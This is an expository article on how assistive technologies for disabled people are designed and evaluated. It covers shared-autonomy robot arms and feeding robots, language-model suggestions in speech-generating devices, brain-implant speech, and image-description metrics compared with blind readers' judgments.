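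Developers often let α rise with the software's confidence that it has identified the user's goal. *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) describes a common rule with three settings: the confidence at which help begins, the confidence at which it reaches its maximum, and the maximum value of α. If these are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, a confidence of 0.5 is halfway between the two thresholds and gives α = 0.4, while any confidence above 0.7 gives α = 0.8. The rule doesn't reflect how much help the user wants unless the user can change the settings.

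### Experiments with disabled users

*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) compared manual control of a robot arm with almost complete automation. Ten people with spinal cord injuries in the neck, each randomly assigned to one mode, practised with the arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. Manual users moved and turned the gripper themselves. Automatic users clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm went to it and grasped it. Both groups fetched six everyday objects from two shelves, which most of the ten could not do without the arm.

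The automatic mode took much less effort, but its users were no more satisfied. *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, an earlier account of the study by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, reports average scores, on a scale from −3 to +3, for the device's effect on users' lives. Manual users scored 2.19 and automatic users 2.00. The gap is small compared with the differences between individuals, and the automatic group scored higher on the self-esteem part of the scale. By the end, the manual users had also become about as fast as the automatic ones.

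The two groups differed more in how they reacted when things went badly. Among automatic users, those who needed more commands were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90). Among manual users, the link was weak (−0.30). People may forgive their own clumsiness more readily than a machine's, though ten participants are too few to establish this. Nobody tried both modes, so the study can't show which one they would have picked. In interviews afterwards, participants thought they could benefit from automation but also liked being in charge. Kronhardt and colleagues report that the researchers suggested an automatic arm may feel like one more outside helper to rely on.

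Gopinath and colleagues let people choose how much help the arm gave. Engineers normally define an objective function to minimise, such as the time or energy a task takes. Gopinath and colleagues left theirs undefined because they thought comfort, independence and satisfaction also mattered to users and no formula would capture them. They recruited 17 people, four with spinal cord injuries and 13 without. Each person tried the arm with no help and at three preset levels of help, then asked for "more" or "a little less" until satisfied, which took ten minutes on average. An operator turned these requests into changes to the three settings. Everyone did this for two tasks, reaching to grasp an object and reaching to scoop from a bowl, which made 34 rounds in all.

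Some people will give up speed for control. In 7 of the 34 rounds, people chose a setting that made them clearly slower than the maximum level of help did, and in 14 rounds their choice required more mode switches. They had already tried the maximum, so they had reason to know that it worked better by these measures. In 27 of the 34 rounds, however, their choice did not make them clearly slower.

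On the second task, the uninjured participants chose less help than on the first, even though their performance got worse. The four participants with spinal cord injuries chose more. An engineer who tuned the arm on nondisabled volunteers would have concluded that people want less help as they gain practice, and would have been wrong about most or all of the people the arm was for. With their own settings, the four were no longer significantly slower than the uninjured group, but a difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

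Robot feeding is harder to automate because food is soft and varied and the fork goes into someone's mouth. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), a robot fed fruit to ten people with mobility impairments. In the least automated version, users decided how the fork pierced the fruit, and when and at what angle it approached their mouth. In each of the other versions, the software made one of these three decisions. Ratings of control, effort and willingness to use the robot daily did not differ significantly between versions, either among these participants or among eight more people with impairments who watched videos of the robot instead.

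The six participants with the most limited movement gave higher ratings than the other four, but they were more positive about the robot in general, so their ratings do not show that they wanted more automation. One of them, however, told the researchers that he or she would like to give a single command and then control only the robot's speed.

Even the least automated version did far more than a teleoperated arm. One participant, who already had an arm without such software, estimated that picking up and eating one piece of fruit with it would take about 45 minutes. The trials took 1.5 minutes on average. The study found little preference among versions that all automated most of the task, so it provides little evidence about whether people would accept doing that work themselves.

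In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024) asked a larger group directly how much automation they wanted. At a rehabilitation trade fair in Düsseldorf, 24 wheelchair users with varied conditions steered an arm that suggested likely movements for them to accept, then rated their preferred level of automation from 0 (none) to 10 (a fully automatic robot). The most common answer was 5, many people gave lower ones, and nobody chose the highest levels. Participants said they wanted to stay independent of technical devices, but agreed that some automation would be useful or even essential for them. Each had used the arm only briefly, and some would have liked a manual option, which the system did not offer.

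### Sense of agency

According to the comparator model, an influential theory of the sense of agency, people compare the result of an action with the result they expected, and feel less in control if they notice a mismatch. Someone who pushes a joystick to the right and sees the robot arm move mostly forwards should therefore feel less in control.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested this with 24 people from a participant pool at Carnegie Mellon University, more than half of them aged 18 to 24. They did not recruit people with disabilities, and they warn against applying the results directly to disabled users. Participants used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a can, without knowing whether α was set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. After each of these trials, they rated four statements, including one that the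 arm had moved as if it was obeying their will.

As α rose, people felt less in control and the gripper took a shorter path. People tended to feel more in control when the path was longer (the correlation between path length and sense of agency was 0.52). But in some trials with a high α, the path was close to the shortest possible and the person still rated their sense of agency above the neutral point. Collier and colleagues also cite experiments outside robotics in which automation strengthened people's sense of agency.

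The software in this study always had the correct target object. A system that has to infer the target will sometimes pull towards the wrong object, which would probably reduce the user's sense of agency further.

Collier and colleagues propose monitoring the problem while the arm is moving by continuously calculating the angle between the direction the user commands and the direction the arm takes, which was 45 and 76 degrees in the example above. In their data, large angles went with a weaker sense of agency. The angle is a proxy measure and would make a poor objective function on its own, because the simplest way to keep it at zero is to give the user no help.

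### When a default looks like a choice

In the second part of the study, Collier and colleagues gave the same people a dial to change α at any time, including before they started to move the arm. The researchers set the dial to 0.5 at the start of each trial to avoid steering people towards either extreme. In 53.6% of the 192 trials, the average value of α was at or near 0.5.

Participants may have preferred an even split, or they may just have left the dial where it started. In two thirds of the trials, they did not adjust it once the arm was moving. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have biased the result, and suspect that turning a dial while steering was too much to attend to. Participants chose full automation in about 20% of trials and no automation in about 5%. The same people had felt less in control with a high α, so a weaker sense of agency did not necessarily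 make them want less help.

A single starting value can't separate a preference from inertia. Suppose people move the dial only part of the way from where it starts to where they would ideally like it:

final setting = start + m × (ideal − start)

Here m is 0 for someone who never touches the dial and 1 for someone who always moves it all the way to their ideal setting. If the dial starts at 0.5 and a person leaves it at 0.6, their ideal could be 0.6 with m = 1, 0.7 with m = 0.5, or even 1 with m = 0.2. Suppose the same person ends at 0.45 when the dial starts at 0.2, and at 0.75 when it starts at 0.8. Only an ideal of 0.7 with m = 0.5 fits both results. Researchers could therefore vary the starting value at random and check whether people's final settings depend on it.

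Much of the other evidence about preferences has a similar weakness. Gopinath and colleagues started the first round of tuning at a medium level of help. In the study by Goldau and colleagues, the most popular answer was the midpoint of the scale, and people answered just after using a system that was itself a compromise between manual and automatic control.

The changes people made between the two tasks in Gopinath and colleagues' study are better evidence. Each person began the second task with their own setting from the first, so inertia would have left it unchanged. Injured and uninjured participants changed their settings in opposite directions, which a shared default can't explain.

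Defaults probably matter more outside the laboratory. Changing a setting takes more effort for someone who steers with a mouth joystick or tires quickly. If most of a company's customers leave α at the default of 0.5, they tolerate that setting but may not prefer it.

### Working out what the user wants

Software usually doesn't have the user's goal in advance. It can infer the goal from the user's behaviour, prompt the user for it, or try to increase what the user can do, whatever the goal is.

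To infer a goal, Gopinath and colleagues calculated a confidence score for each object within reach:

confidence = w₁ × agreement + w₂ × e^(−d)

Agreement measures how closely the user's command matches the one the software would give if that object were the target. For two commands at full speed, it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The distance from the gripper to the object is d, and nearer objects score higher. The weights w₁ and w₂ depend on the task. The software then assumes the user wants the object with the highest score.

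Suppose both weights are 0.5, a mug is 0.2 metres from the gripper, and the user wants a box 0.6 metres away. If she can push the joystick straight towards the box, with the mug 60 degrees to one side, the box scores 0.77 and the mug 0.66. But the joystick may be in a mode that only lets her push 45 degrees away from the box and 30 degrees away from the mug. The box then scores 0.63 and the mug 0.84. With the settings in the earlier example, the software would take 80% of the control and move the arm towards the mug. Mistakes like this are most likely for people with the most limited controls, who also have the most trouble correcting them.

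*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) describes a method that helps throughout the movement, even when the user's goal is still uncertain. Blending based on confidence has to wait until the confidence passes a threshold. Both methods choose from goals that the developers thought of, which in these experiments were objects to reach, so they leave out the goal of doing the task unaided.

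Asking the user avoids this problem but takes effort. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) distinguish customisation, in which the user specifies a change to a robot's behaviour, from adaptation, in which the robot initiates it. Customisation is more transparent, but it takes time and concentration and disadvantages people who lack technical confidence. Adaptation saves users this work but often relies on assumptions about an average user. One compromise is for the robot to ask only when necessary. A participant in the feeding study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggested that the robot work automatically until it failed to pick up a piece of food, and then ask how to proceed.

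*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* describes a similar robot, which Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues developed with two quadriplegic men as fellow researchers. The user selects each bite on a screen and can pause the arm at any time, then choose from several next steps or steer it directly. One of the men ate ten meals with it over five days at home. In difficult lighting, the software sometimes failed to locate his face, so he steered the fork to his mouth himself. He worked out a resting position for the arm from which this took a single button press.

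He achieved three of the five goals he had set himself for the week: eating while watching television, eating dinner with a carer, and feeding himself while a carer did something else. He could not eat breakfast or a snack while working, because the robot needed too much of his attention. The robot was also slow. When six people tried it in a cafeteria, offices and a conference room, their median times per bite ranged from one minute to almost two and a half, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. He still called it "weirdly empowering" to decide to eat something and do it himself, even if it took three times as long. As one of the robot's designers, he may have been more patient with it than most users would be.

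A carer with a fork would easily outperform the robot if success were measured by time per bite. Measured against the man's own goals, the robot succeeded at dinner and failed at breakfast.

### Increasing what the user can do

The empowerment objective does without goals. Empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define it for a person in state s as

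E = I(A ; S | s)

where A is the person's next few actions and S is the state of the world after them. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the actions tells an observer about the outcome. The original definition takes the highest value that any way of choosing actions could achieve. Yang and colleagues use a version called effective empowerment, which depends on how the person is modelled as choosing.

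For example, a wheelchair user who picks at random from four moves, each leading to a different place, has 2 bits of empowerment over one step. If obstacles block two of the moves, so that both leave her where she is, her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If obstacles block all four, it is zero. A robot that maximised her empowerment would clear the way in every direction without needing to know where she wanted to go.

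This protects the user from a wrong guess, but it gives all outcomes equal weight, so access to an empty corner counts as much as access to the kitchen. It also helps little when someone already knows what they want, like the participant who wished to give one command and be fed.

### When helping the user gets in a carer's way

Yang and colleagues showed in a simulation that an assistant can increase one person's options by reducing another's. They placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of five squares by five, with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective took the bystander into account. Yang and colleagues counted the bystander as disempowered if he or she ended up with less empowerment than alongside an assistant that acted at random. They tested 100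 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant:

| What the assistant could do | Layouts with a disempowered bystander: maximising the user's empowerment | Layouts with a disempowered bystander: inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

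The two objectives differed significantly only for the assistants that could move any box. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant learned to freeze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with helping the user. The other assistant had less to gain from freezing the bystander because its objective, the user's empowerment, was calculated as if the bystander moved at random. An assistant could also harm the bystander by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

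No people took part, and the percentages count layouts but don't measure how much the bystander lost in each. A real carer could also push the box aside or switch the robot off. But the problem can arise wherever two people need the same space. For example, a robot arm that waits above the kitchen counter for its user's next command is in the way of a carer who wants to cook there.

The disabled person can also be the bystander, as in Yang and colleagues' example of a nurse's robot that obstructs a patient. If a care home bought robots to save staff time and judged them only by the time saved, nobody would measure what the residents lost.

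As a partial remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum gave both people equal weight, and they point out that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. In a home, equal weights would mean that a carer's empowerment counts as much as that of the person who can't eat without the arm.

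Carers also affect whether anyone uses the robot. *A Community-Centered Design Framework for Robot-Assisted Feeding Systems* (Bhattacharjee, 2019) drew on research with five potential users and five carers in an assisted-living community, and on interviews with fifteen experts. It treated feeding as a service that depends on relationships between people. The home trial by Nanavati and colleagues supports this. Carers had to prepare food that the fork could pick up, and one thought the robot too limited for the man's tastes. The man expected carers to offer to feed him themselves if setting up the robot took too long, and he thought that would be reasonable.

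The robot also freed carers to do other things, and one did the laundry while he ate. The man believed he could have eaten while working if the researchers had not been there. He would have left the plate out all day and taken a bite every half hour or so, without feeling guilty, because nobody would have been waiting for him to finish.

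## Speech-generating devices: speed or the speaker's own words

People who cannot rely on speech use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which ranges from letter boards to devices that read typed text aloud. Beneteau (2026) estimates that 0.5 to 1.5% of the population use it, including people with cerebral palsy, autism and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Speed matters because a person who types in order to speak usually has someone waiting for the answer. Conventional devices speak exactly the words the user enters. Newer ones also suggest words and sentences generated by a language model, which can save a lot of time but makes it less clear whose words they are.

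### Why typing to speak is slow

People usually speak at more than 150 words a minute. In *What I Think about When I Type about Talking*, Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson (2025) put the typical rate at 8 to 10 words a minute for AAC users who type with one finger, a mouse or their eyes, and at about 1.7 for those who use switch scanning. An eye-gaze user selects a letter by looking at it for a moment. In switch scanning, a highlight moves over groups of letters and then over single letters, and the user presses a switch when it reaches the right one.

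*I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) draws on a seven-month log of face-to-face conversation by Tobias Weinberg, who has used AAC for over a decade. His messages averaged 8.5 words, which take about three seconds to say at 150 words a minute, nearly a minute to type at 9 words a minute, and five minutes at 1.7.

### How a language model saves keystrokes

A language model estimates which letters or words are likely to come next. AAC devices have used simple language models for decades to complete words. Large language models can also propose whole sentences, by continuing what the user has typed or by expanding an abbreviation.

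Suppose someone wants to say "can you open the window please", which has 30 characters including spaces. With word prediction, she might type "c" and pick "can", pick "you", type "op" and pick "open", pick "the", type "wi" and pick "window", then type "p" and pick "please". If the device lets her type just the first letter of each word, she enters "cyotwp" and picks the sentence from a list.

| Method | Actions | Keystrokes saved |
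|---|---|---|
| Spelling everything out | 30 | 0% |
| Word prediction | 12 | 60% |
| First letters only | 7 | 77% |

The same six letters also stand for "can you order the wine please". The model predicts which phrase she means from context, such as what the other person just said. If the prediction is wrong, she has to add letters or start again.

Abbreviations save less time than the reduction in keystrokes suggests, because the user also has to think of the abbreviation and read the suggestions. If this takes seven seconds, and a word is counted as the usual five characters, using the abbreviation cuts the time to enter the sentence from 40 seconds to about 16 for someone who types 9 words a minute, but only from 10 seconds to about 9 for someone who types 36 words a minute on a phone.

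SpeakFaster, an early system of this kind, showed the same pattern. In *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*, Cai and colleagues (2024) calculated from a simulation that it would save 57% more motor actions than an ordinary predictive keyboard. Nineteen people who did not use AAC made fewer movements when they tried it on a phone, as predicted, but their typing speed changed little. Two eye-gaze users with ALS typed 29 to 60% faster. A company that tested the system only on nondisabled people might have abandoned it, though two users are too few to show how much others would gain.

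### The case for speed

AAC users have their own reasons for wanting speed. Waller and colleagues cite research in which a half-second pause disrupted a conversation and a pause of more than three seconds created an awkward silence. Longer pauses also lowered people's opinion of the AAC user. For *Why So Serious?* (2024), Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues interviewed seven AAC users about humour. Six said that the moment for a joke passes quickly and that they always feel behind. One described hearing something funny while typing something else and being unable to react without losing the unfinished sentence.

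Typing is also tiring. Eye-gaze users get eye strain, and switch users may need several presses for each letter. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) point out in *It's Complicated* that brain-controlled and eye-controlled systems require constant attention and give users few chances to rest.

Slowness also changes what people say. One of the seven told the interviewers, "Sometimes you have to sacrifice what you would want to say". Others store phrases in advance and use them whenever they roughly fit. So a message someone typed without AI may already be a cut-down version of what she meant, and a faster system could bring her closer to her own words.

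### Speech from a brain implant

The fastest systems skip typing. When someone with paralysis tries to speak, the part of the brain that controls the mouth and tongue is still active, and electrodes implanted there can pick up its signals. Software estimates which speech sounds the person is attempting, and language models find the most likely words.

One early implant listed in *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* produced a median of 15.2 words a minute, with about a quarter of them wrong. Later systems reached 62 and 78 words a minute, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. These results came from research settings. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS who used an implant at home for more than 3,800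 hours, mostly without researchers present. He kept a full-time job and spoke 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. Before the implant, he had managed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 through people trained to interpret his speech.

The study's two measures of accuracy give different impressions. In tests where the man repeated sentences from a screen, the software got more than 99% of words right when he tried to speak aloud. In daily life, he rated each sentence himself, strictly enough that "cats" for "cat" counted as an error. By his ratings, 53.3% of sentences were correct at once, 12.9% were correct after he fixed them, 26.1% were mostly correct, and the remaining 8% or so were wrong.

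Part of the gap arises because a sentence is correct only if every word in it is. If the software gets each word right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets a whole sentence of n words right with probability pⁿ. His sentences averaged 10.7 words. At 99% accuracy per word, about 90% of sentences that long would be perfect. At 96.5%, his score on the test when he mouthed words silently, about 68% would be. The observed 53.3% corresponds to roughly 94% accuracy per word. Card and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder was less accurate in free conversation than in tests.

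He increasingly chose to mouth words silently because it took less effort. It was also faster, though less accurate in tests. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have told him to keep using his voice.

Some of the errors are hard for a listener to spot because the language model turns uncertain signals into plausible English. One sentence he rated "mostly correct" was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales".

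Not every AAC user hopes for a brain implant. *Discussing future AAC* describes a public discussion that AAC users and researchers organised partly because they felt media attention to implants was stifling debate about what else people might want.

### What AAC users say about suggestions

In *The less I type, the better* (2023), Valencia, Cave and colleagues had 12 AAC users try a language model for lengthening short replies, answering questions about their lives and asking for help. The users expected it to save time and effort, but they wanted the phrases to match their own style.

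After their interviews, Weinberg and colleagues tested how much control people would give up for a well-timed joke. Five AAC users chatted with a researcher using up to four versions of a joke-writing program. In one version, the user chose parts of the conversation for the joke to refer to. The most automatic version wrote a joke from the last few sentences by itself. Users thought the version that let them choose parts of the conversation matched their intentions best. Three of the four who tried the automatic version rated it effective, and two liked it best because it was simple.

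Weinberg and colleagues conclude that AAC users will trade control for speed when timing is critical, but this is true of only some of them. One person asked the automatic version for a new joke at least 24 times, used three of its suggestions after editing them, and otherwise typed their own jokes. Another ignored all the suggestions, possibly because his on-screen keyboard covered them. Four of the seven people interviewed had said that expressing themselves well mattered more than timing.

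Training a model on the user's own speech may not remove the conflict between speed and the speaker's own words. Weinberg and colleagues trained one on an AAC user's logged messages, and he used it for three months. He accepted a suggestion in only 153 of 6,564 messages (2.3%), and most often took a single word. Messages with an accepted suggestion averaged 41.7 words a minute, compared with 31.4 for messages without one. The suggestions may not have caused the difference, since he probably accepted them when he was saying something familiar. He also types much faster than most AAC users, so he has less to gain.

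The model did well when he explained his research, and it switched fluently between English and Argentine Spanish, as he does. When he was late for a flight, he rejected all 130 suggestions it made at the airport. It also brought up his religious background in conversations that had nothing to do with religion. Collecting data to train the model made him censor himself. He stopped swearing and making dark jokes while the app was recording, and once went back to an ordinary notes app to complain about a neighbour. Before training, he filtered out offensive messages because he did not trust the model to swear at the right moment.

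GenieTalk, a prototype that Annalu Waller has used occasionally since 2019, stores everything she has spoken and offers it again as she types, rather than generating new sentences. If it offers "I went home last night in a taxi", she can select the first five words and type a new ending. Waller, who researches AAC and sometimes uses it herself, said, "This is the first time I feel like I'm communicating with my voice". The method keeps her phrasing, but it can't help much when she wants to say something she has never said before. She helped design it, so other users may like it less.

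Beth Moulam, an AAC user and blogger, is concerned about people who have less control over their devices than Waller or Weinberg. In *Techno-ethics, AI and AAC* (August 2026), she warned that predicted responses might give vulnerable users answers they would not have chosen. She thinks a button for switching AI on or off is inadequate because a user might press it by accident or misunderstand it. She also objects to AI voices that require a subscription or an internet connection, since a user who loses either could be left unable to speak.

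Moulam also worries that makers will replace models built for AAC users with mainstream ones that are worse at predicting what disabled people want to say. Users would then have to spell out more words. A language model speeds up common wording but not unusual wording, so it encourages people to talk like everyone else even if nobody set out to normalise their speech. Waller and colleagues mention an AAC user who wants to keep his unusual sentence structure because it is part of how he wants others to see him.

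### When a suggestion is good enough

A user who accepts a suggestion may be saying exactly what she meant, or she may have decided that her own version wasn't worth the effort. Which of these happens depends partly on how fast she can type. She will rewrite a suggestion if

v > k × t

where v is the longest time she would spend to get her own wording, k is the number of keystrokes the rewrite needs, and t is the time per keystroke.

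Suppose a friend asks a device user about her weekend. The device suggests "It was good, thanks", but she would rather say "It was a bit of a circus", which takes 24 keystrokes. Typing that would take about nine seconds at Weinberg's unassisted speed and nearly three minutes at 1.7 words a minute. If she is willing to spend up to 30 seconds to use her own wording, she will type it at the faster speed and accept the suggestion at the slower one. The people who accept the most suggestions may therefore be those who take longest to type their own words.

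Words per minute can't reveal this problem, because every accepted suggestion raises the score, whether or not it fits. Frisch and colleagues argue that developers need to combine speed with other measures, which should reflect what AAC users consider important. They propose ways to evaluate six aspects of an AAC system:

| Aspect of the system | Ways to evaluate it |
|---|---|
| Speed and accuracy | Words per minute, correction rates, users' ratings of their own logs, success at a task |
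| Physical and mental effort | Switch presses per selection, workload questionnaires |
| Sounding the way the user wants | Ratings of whether the voice feels like the user's own, diaries |
| Switching between languages and social settings | Interviews about where the user communicates, then tests and satisfaction ratings |
| Taking part in fast conversation | Delay before the user gets a turn, interviews with conversation partners |
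| Needs that change with fatigue or illness | Diaries about whether the system adapted at the right moments |

Frisch and colleagues suggest AI features that, they say, AAC users have not yet tested. But other studies have already reported results for several of the measures, and these results show where each measure could fail to detect a suggestion that was only good enough.

A correction rate is easy to collect, but a low one can mean either that the suggestions are good or that correcting them is too much trouble. The man with the implant rated about 47% of his sentences as less than perfect when they first appeared, and he corrected 12.9%. Counting corrections would have missed nearly three quarters of the sentences he knew contained a mistake. He may not have minded those mistakes, since a listener can often work out what a slightly garbled sentence means.

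He found the others through his own ratings. Frisch and colleagues suggest that AAC users could likewise review their logs and rate how accurate each AI-assisted message was and how much control they had kept. This is probably the best of the measures, because only the speaker knows what she meant. But reviewing logs takes time, and people may censor themselves, as Weinberg did, if they know someone will keep their words.

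A suggestion can also change what the user means to say. One woman in the humour study, asked how well the automatic program had matched her intentions, answered, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it". Weinberg once accepted the ending "and later analyzed the themes in the responses", which he had not planned to say, but it was accurate and he was happy with it. On average he rated his control over his voice 3.94 out of 5, yet he also noticed that the model's suggestions steered him towards familiar topics and vocabulary.

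Influence like this is not always a loss. People who speak aloud also pick up words from each other and discover what they think halfway through a sentence. It would be more worrying if someone gradually stopped saying things the model did not suggest, and she might not notice this in her own logs. Researchers could look for it by switching suggestions off for a random selection of messages and comparing their vocabulary and subjects with those of the other messages. They would need to account for people shortening their messages to save time when they have no suggestions.

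The remaining measure in the table's first row is whether the message achieved its purpose. It works well for ordering a pizza or asking someone to open a window. Waller and colleagues note that much conversation has no such goal and that people often talk just to keep each other company. "It was good, thanks" would pass almost any test of success as an answer to a question about the weekend. Measuring only practical success would also repeat an old mistake in AAC. An AAC user quoted in AAC Learning Center's *External challenges for individuals who need or use AAC* remembers that everyone wanted to start with vocabulary for "wants and needs", but the user wanted to make jokes and talk about feelings.

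Developers can also use a language model to judge whether suggestions mean the same as sentences people wrote. This avoids penalising harmless changes of wording, but it may ignore the wording that made a sentence recognisably someone's own.

Making suggestions easier to correct would help, whichever measure developers use. Weinberg's app let him accept a suggestion up to any word he chose, and GenieTalk lets users do the same with old sentences. If the woman with the chaotic weekend could keep "It was" from the suggestion, she would save seven of her 24 keystrokes. Typing the rest at 1.7 words a minute would still take her two minutes.

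### The conversation partner

AI can help an AAC user meet some of a conversation partner's expectations while disappointing others. A faster reply avoids an awkward silence but may make the partner wonder who is speaking. After Weinberg started using the new app, a friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me".

Weinberg usually shows people his phone screen as he types, which lets them reply sooner. With the new app, they also saw the model's suggestions and sometimes took them for his words before he had accepted them. He could hide the screen, but that would slow the conversation down again.

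In earlier research cited by Weinberg and colleagues, some AAC users feared that conversation partners would think them lazy or unable to communicate if they used AI. In Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn't Wait*, an AAC user describes choosing AI suggestions and an AI voice because conversations moved too fast. The writer also takes seriously the question of whose words they are. According to Moulam, the European Union's AI Act appears to require AI-generated content to be identifiable. A label might reassure some listeners, but unless it was very precise, it would not distinguish a speaker who accepted one suggested word from one who accepted a whole speech.

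Frisch and colleagues list helping users produce messages that conform to their conversation partners' expectations as a possible benefit of AI. A user may want this in a job interview. As a general aim, it would judge success by the listener's idea of normal conversation, much as people who stutter can be judged by their fluency. Partners can also adapt, by learning to wait and by not assuming that a slow speaker has little to say, though this is easier to ask of friends and colleagues than of a stranger in a shop.

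Some AAC users also want their partners to help. Frisch and colleagues cite a system in which a familiar partner suggests words and the user decides whether to use them. A partner who was with the user at the weekend may suggest "circus" when no language model would.

Conversation partners have their own reasons to care whether the words are the speaker's. During the humour study, a researcher asked one woman what she thought of pineapple on pizza. She let the automatic program answer, and it compared the taste to a "funky dance party in your mouth". The reply was quick and cheerful, and she chose it, but the researcher still couldn't tell whether she liked pineapple. That matters little with pizza, but a doctor who asks where it hurts needs the patient's own answer, even if it takes five minutes.

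## Image descriptions for blind people: sighted raters or blind users as judges

A blind person who asks an app to describe a photograph usually can't compare the description with the picture, whereas an AAC user can tell when a suggested sentence isn't what she meant to say. Blind people can judge whether a description is clear and useful, but they often need a sighted person to tell them whether it is accurate. Developers have mostly asked sighted people to judge all three.

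### How sighted people teach and grade the software

An image-description model learns from pictures paired with captions that people wrote. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes a widely used collection for which online workers wrote more than a million captions. Their instructions were to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details and not give people proper names. The instructions did not specify who would read the captions or what would make a detail important. Training makes the model give a higher probability to the words these workers chose.

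Developers can test a captioning model by comparing its captions with human ones for the same pictures, called references. BLEU, a metric borrowed from machine translation, counts the words and short phrases that a caption shares with the references. Chen and colleagues also scored human captions this way. On the version that counts phrases of up to four words, human captions scored 0.217 out of 1 with five references per picture and 0.471 with forty. A good caption can score badly because people describe the same picture in many ways.

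Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, introduced a metric that needs no references. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP converts an image into a vector, here a list of 512 numbers, and a caption into another vector of the same length. Its training made the vectors of a matching image and caption point in similar directions, and those of mismatched pairs in different ones. CLIPScore is calculated in four steps:

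1. Add "A photo depicts" to the start of the caption and convert the result into a vector, c.
2. Convert the image into a vector, v.
3. Calculate the cosine of the angle between c and v, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. Replace any negative value with 0 and multiply by 2.5, because the cosines in practice ranged only from about 0 to 0.4.

As a formula:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

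A caption with a cosine of 0.3 therefore scores 0.75, whoever is reading it and wherever the picture appears.

On one standard set of expert ratings, CLIPScore had a rank correlation of 0.512 with human judgment, compared with 0.308 for BLEU. Hessel and colleagues also tested CLIPScore on 2,800 ratings of alt text, the text that a screen reader speaks in place of an image, and found a correlation of 0.484. The raters were sighted experts on alt text, and Hessel and colleagues acknowledge that these raters could not directly assess how useful the alt text would be to a blind person.

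The CLIP-based metric did worse on news photographs. For a picture of a room, it scored "The dining room at Elle Decor" above a caption that people preferred, which mentioned the Junior League of New York. The newspaper had printed the picture because of the League's house tour, but nothing in the image showed that.

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) used CLIP as a reward in training. When a metric is used this way, the model learns to write whatever scores well on it.

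### What blind readers thought of the same descriptions

Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, tested whether CLIPScore agrees with blind readers. The researchers paired 18 images with the opening paragraphs of 17 Wikipedia articles in different combinations. A picture of a church, for example, appeared with the articles on roofs, building materials and the Christian cross. Online workers wrote descriptions for each combination. Sixteen blind and low-vision people then rated 68 of the descriptions, with four people rating each one. They judged each description's overall quality, how well it let them imagine the image, and whether its details were relevant to the article. Fifty-nine sighted people also gave ratings, before and after seeing the image.

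The table shows how closely CLIPScore matched the ratings of overall quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The last column gives results for a version that Kreiss and colleagues adapted to consider the article.

| Raters | CLIPScore | CLIPScore with context |
|---|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision readers | 0.075 | 0.201 |
| Sighted readers before seeing the image | −0.013 | 0.238 |
| Sighted readers after seeing the image | 0.139 | 0.331 |

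CLIPScore separated true descriptions from those that belonged to other pictures, but it did not identify which true descriptions were useful. For blind readers, a description's relevance to the article mattered about as much as being able to imagine the image. Taking the article into account raised all three correlations, but a correlation of 0.201 is too low to distinguish confidently from zero with only 68 descriptions.

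CLIPScore also failed to predict sighted readers' ratings, so its main fault here was ignoring context. Blind and sighted people's ratings were correlated on every question, but only blind readers tended to rate longer descriptions more highly. Popular guidelines recommend short descriptions, and CLIP cuts off text after 77 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Length would be a poor training target, though. Kreiss and colleagues also tested SPURTS, a metric that scores the text without using the image. Its scores correlated with blind readers' ratings, mainly because both were higher for longer descriptions. A model trained to maximise SPURTS could score well with a long description of the wrong picture.

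### One photograph, three descriptions

Earlier research cited by Kreiss and colleagues found that blind people wanted to know people's identities and facial expressions in every situation the researchers tested. Their interest in other details, such as hair colour, depended on where the image appeared and what they wanted it for. Clothing, for instance, matters most on a shopping website.

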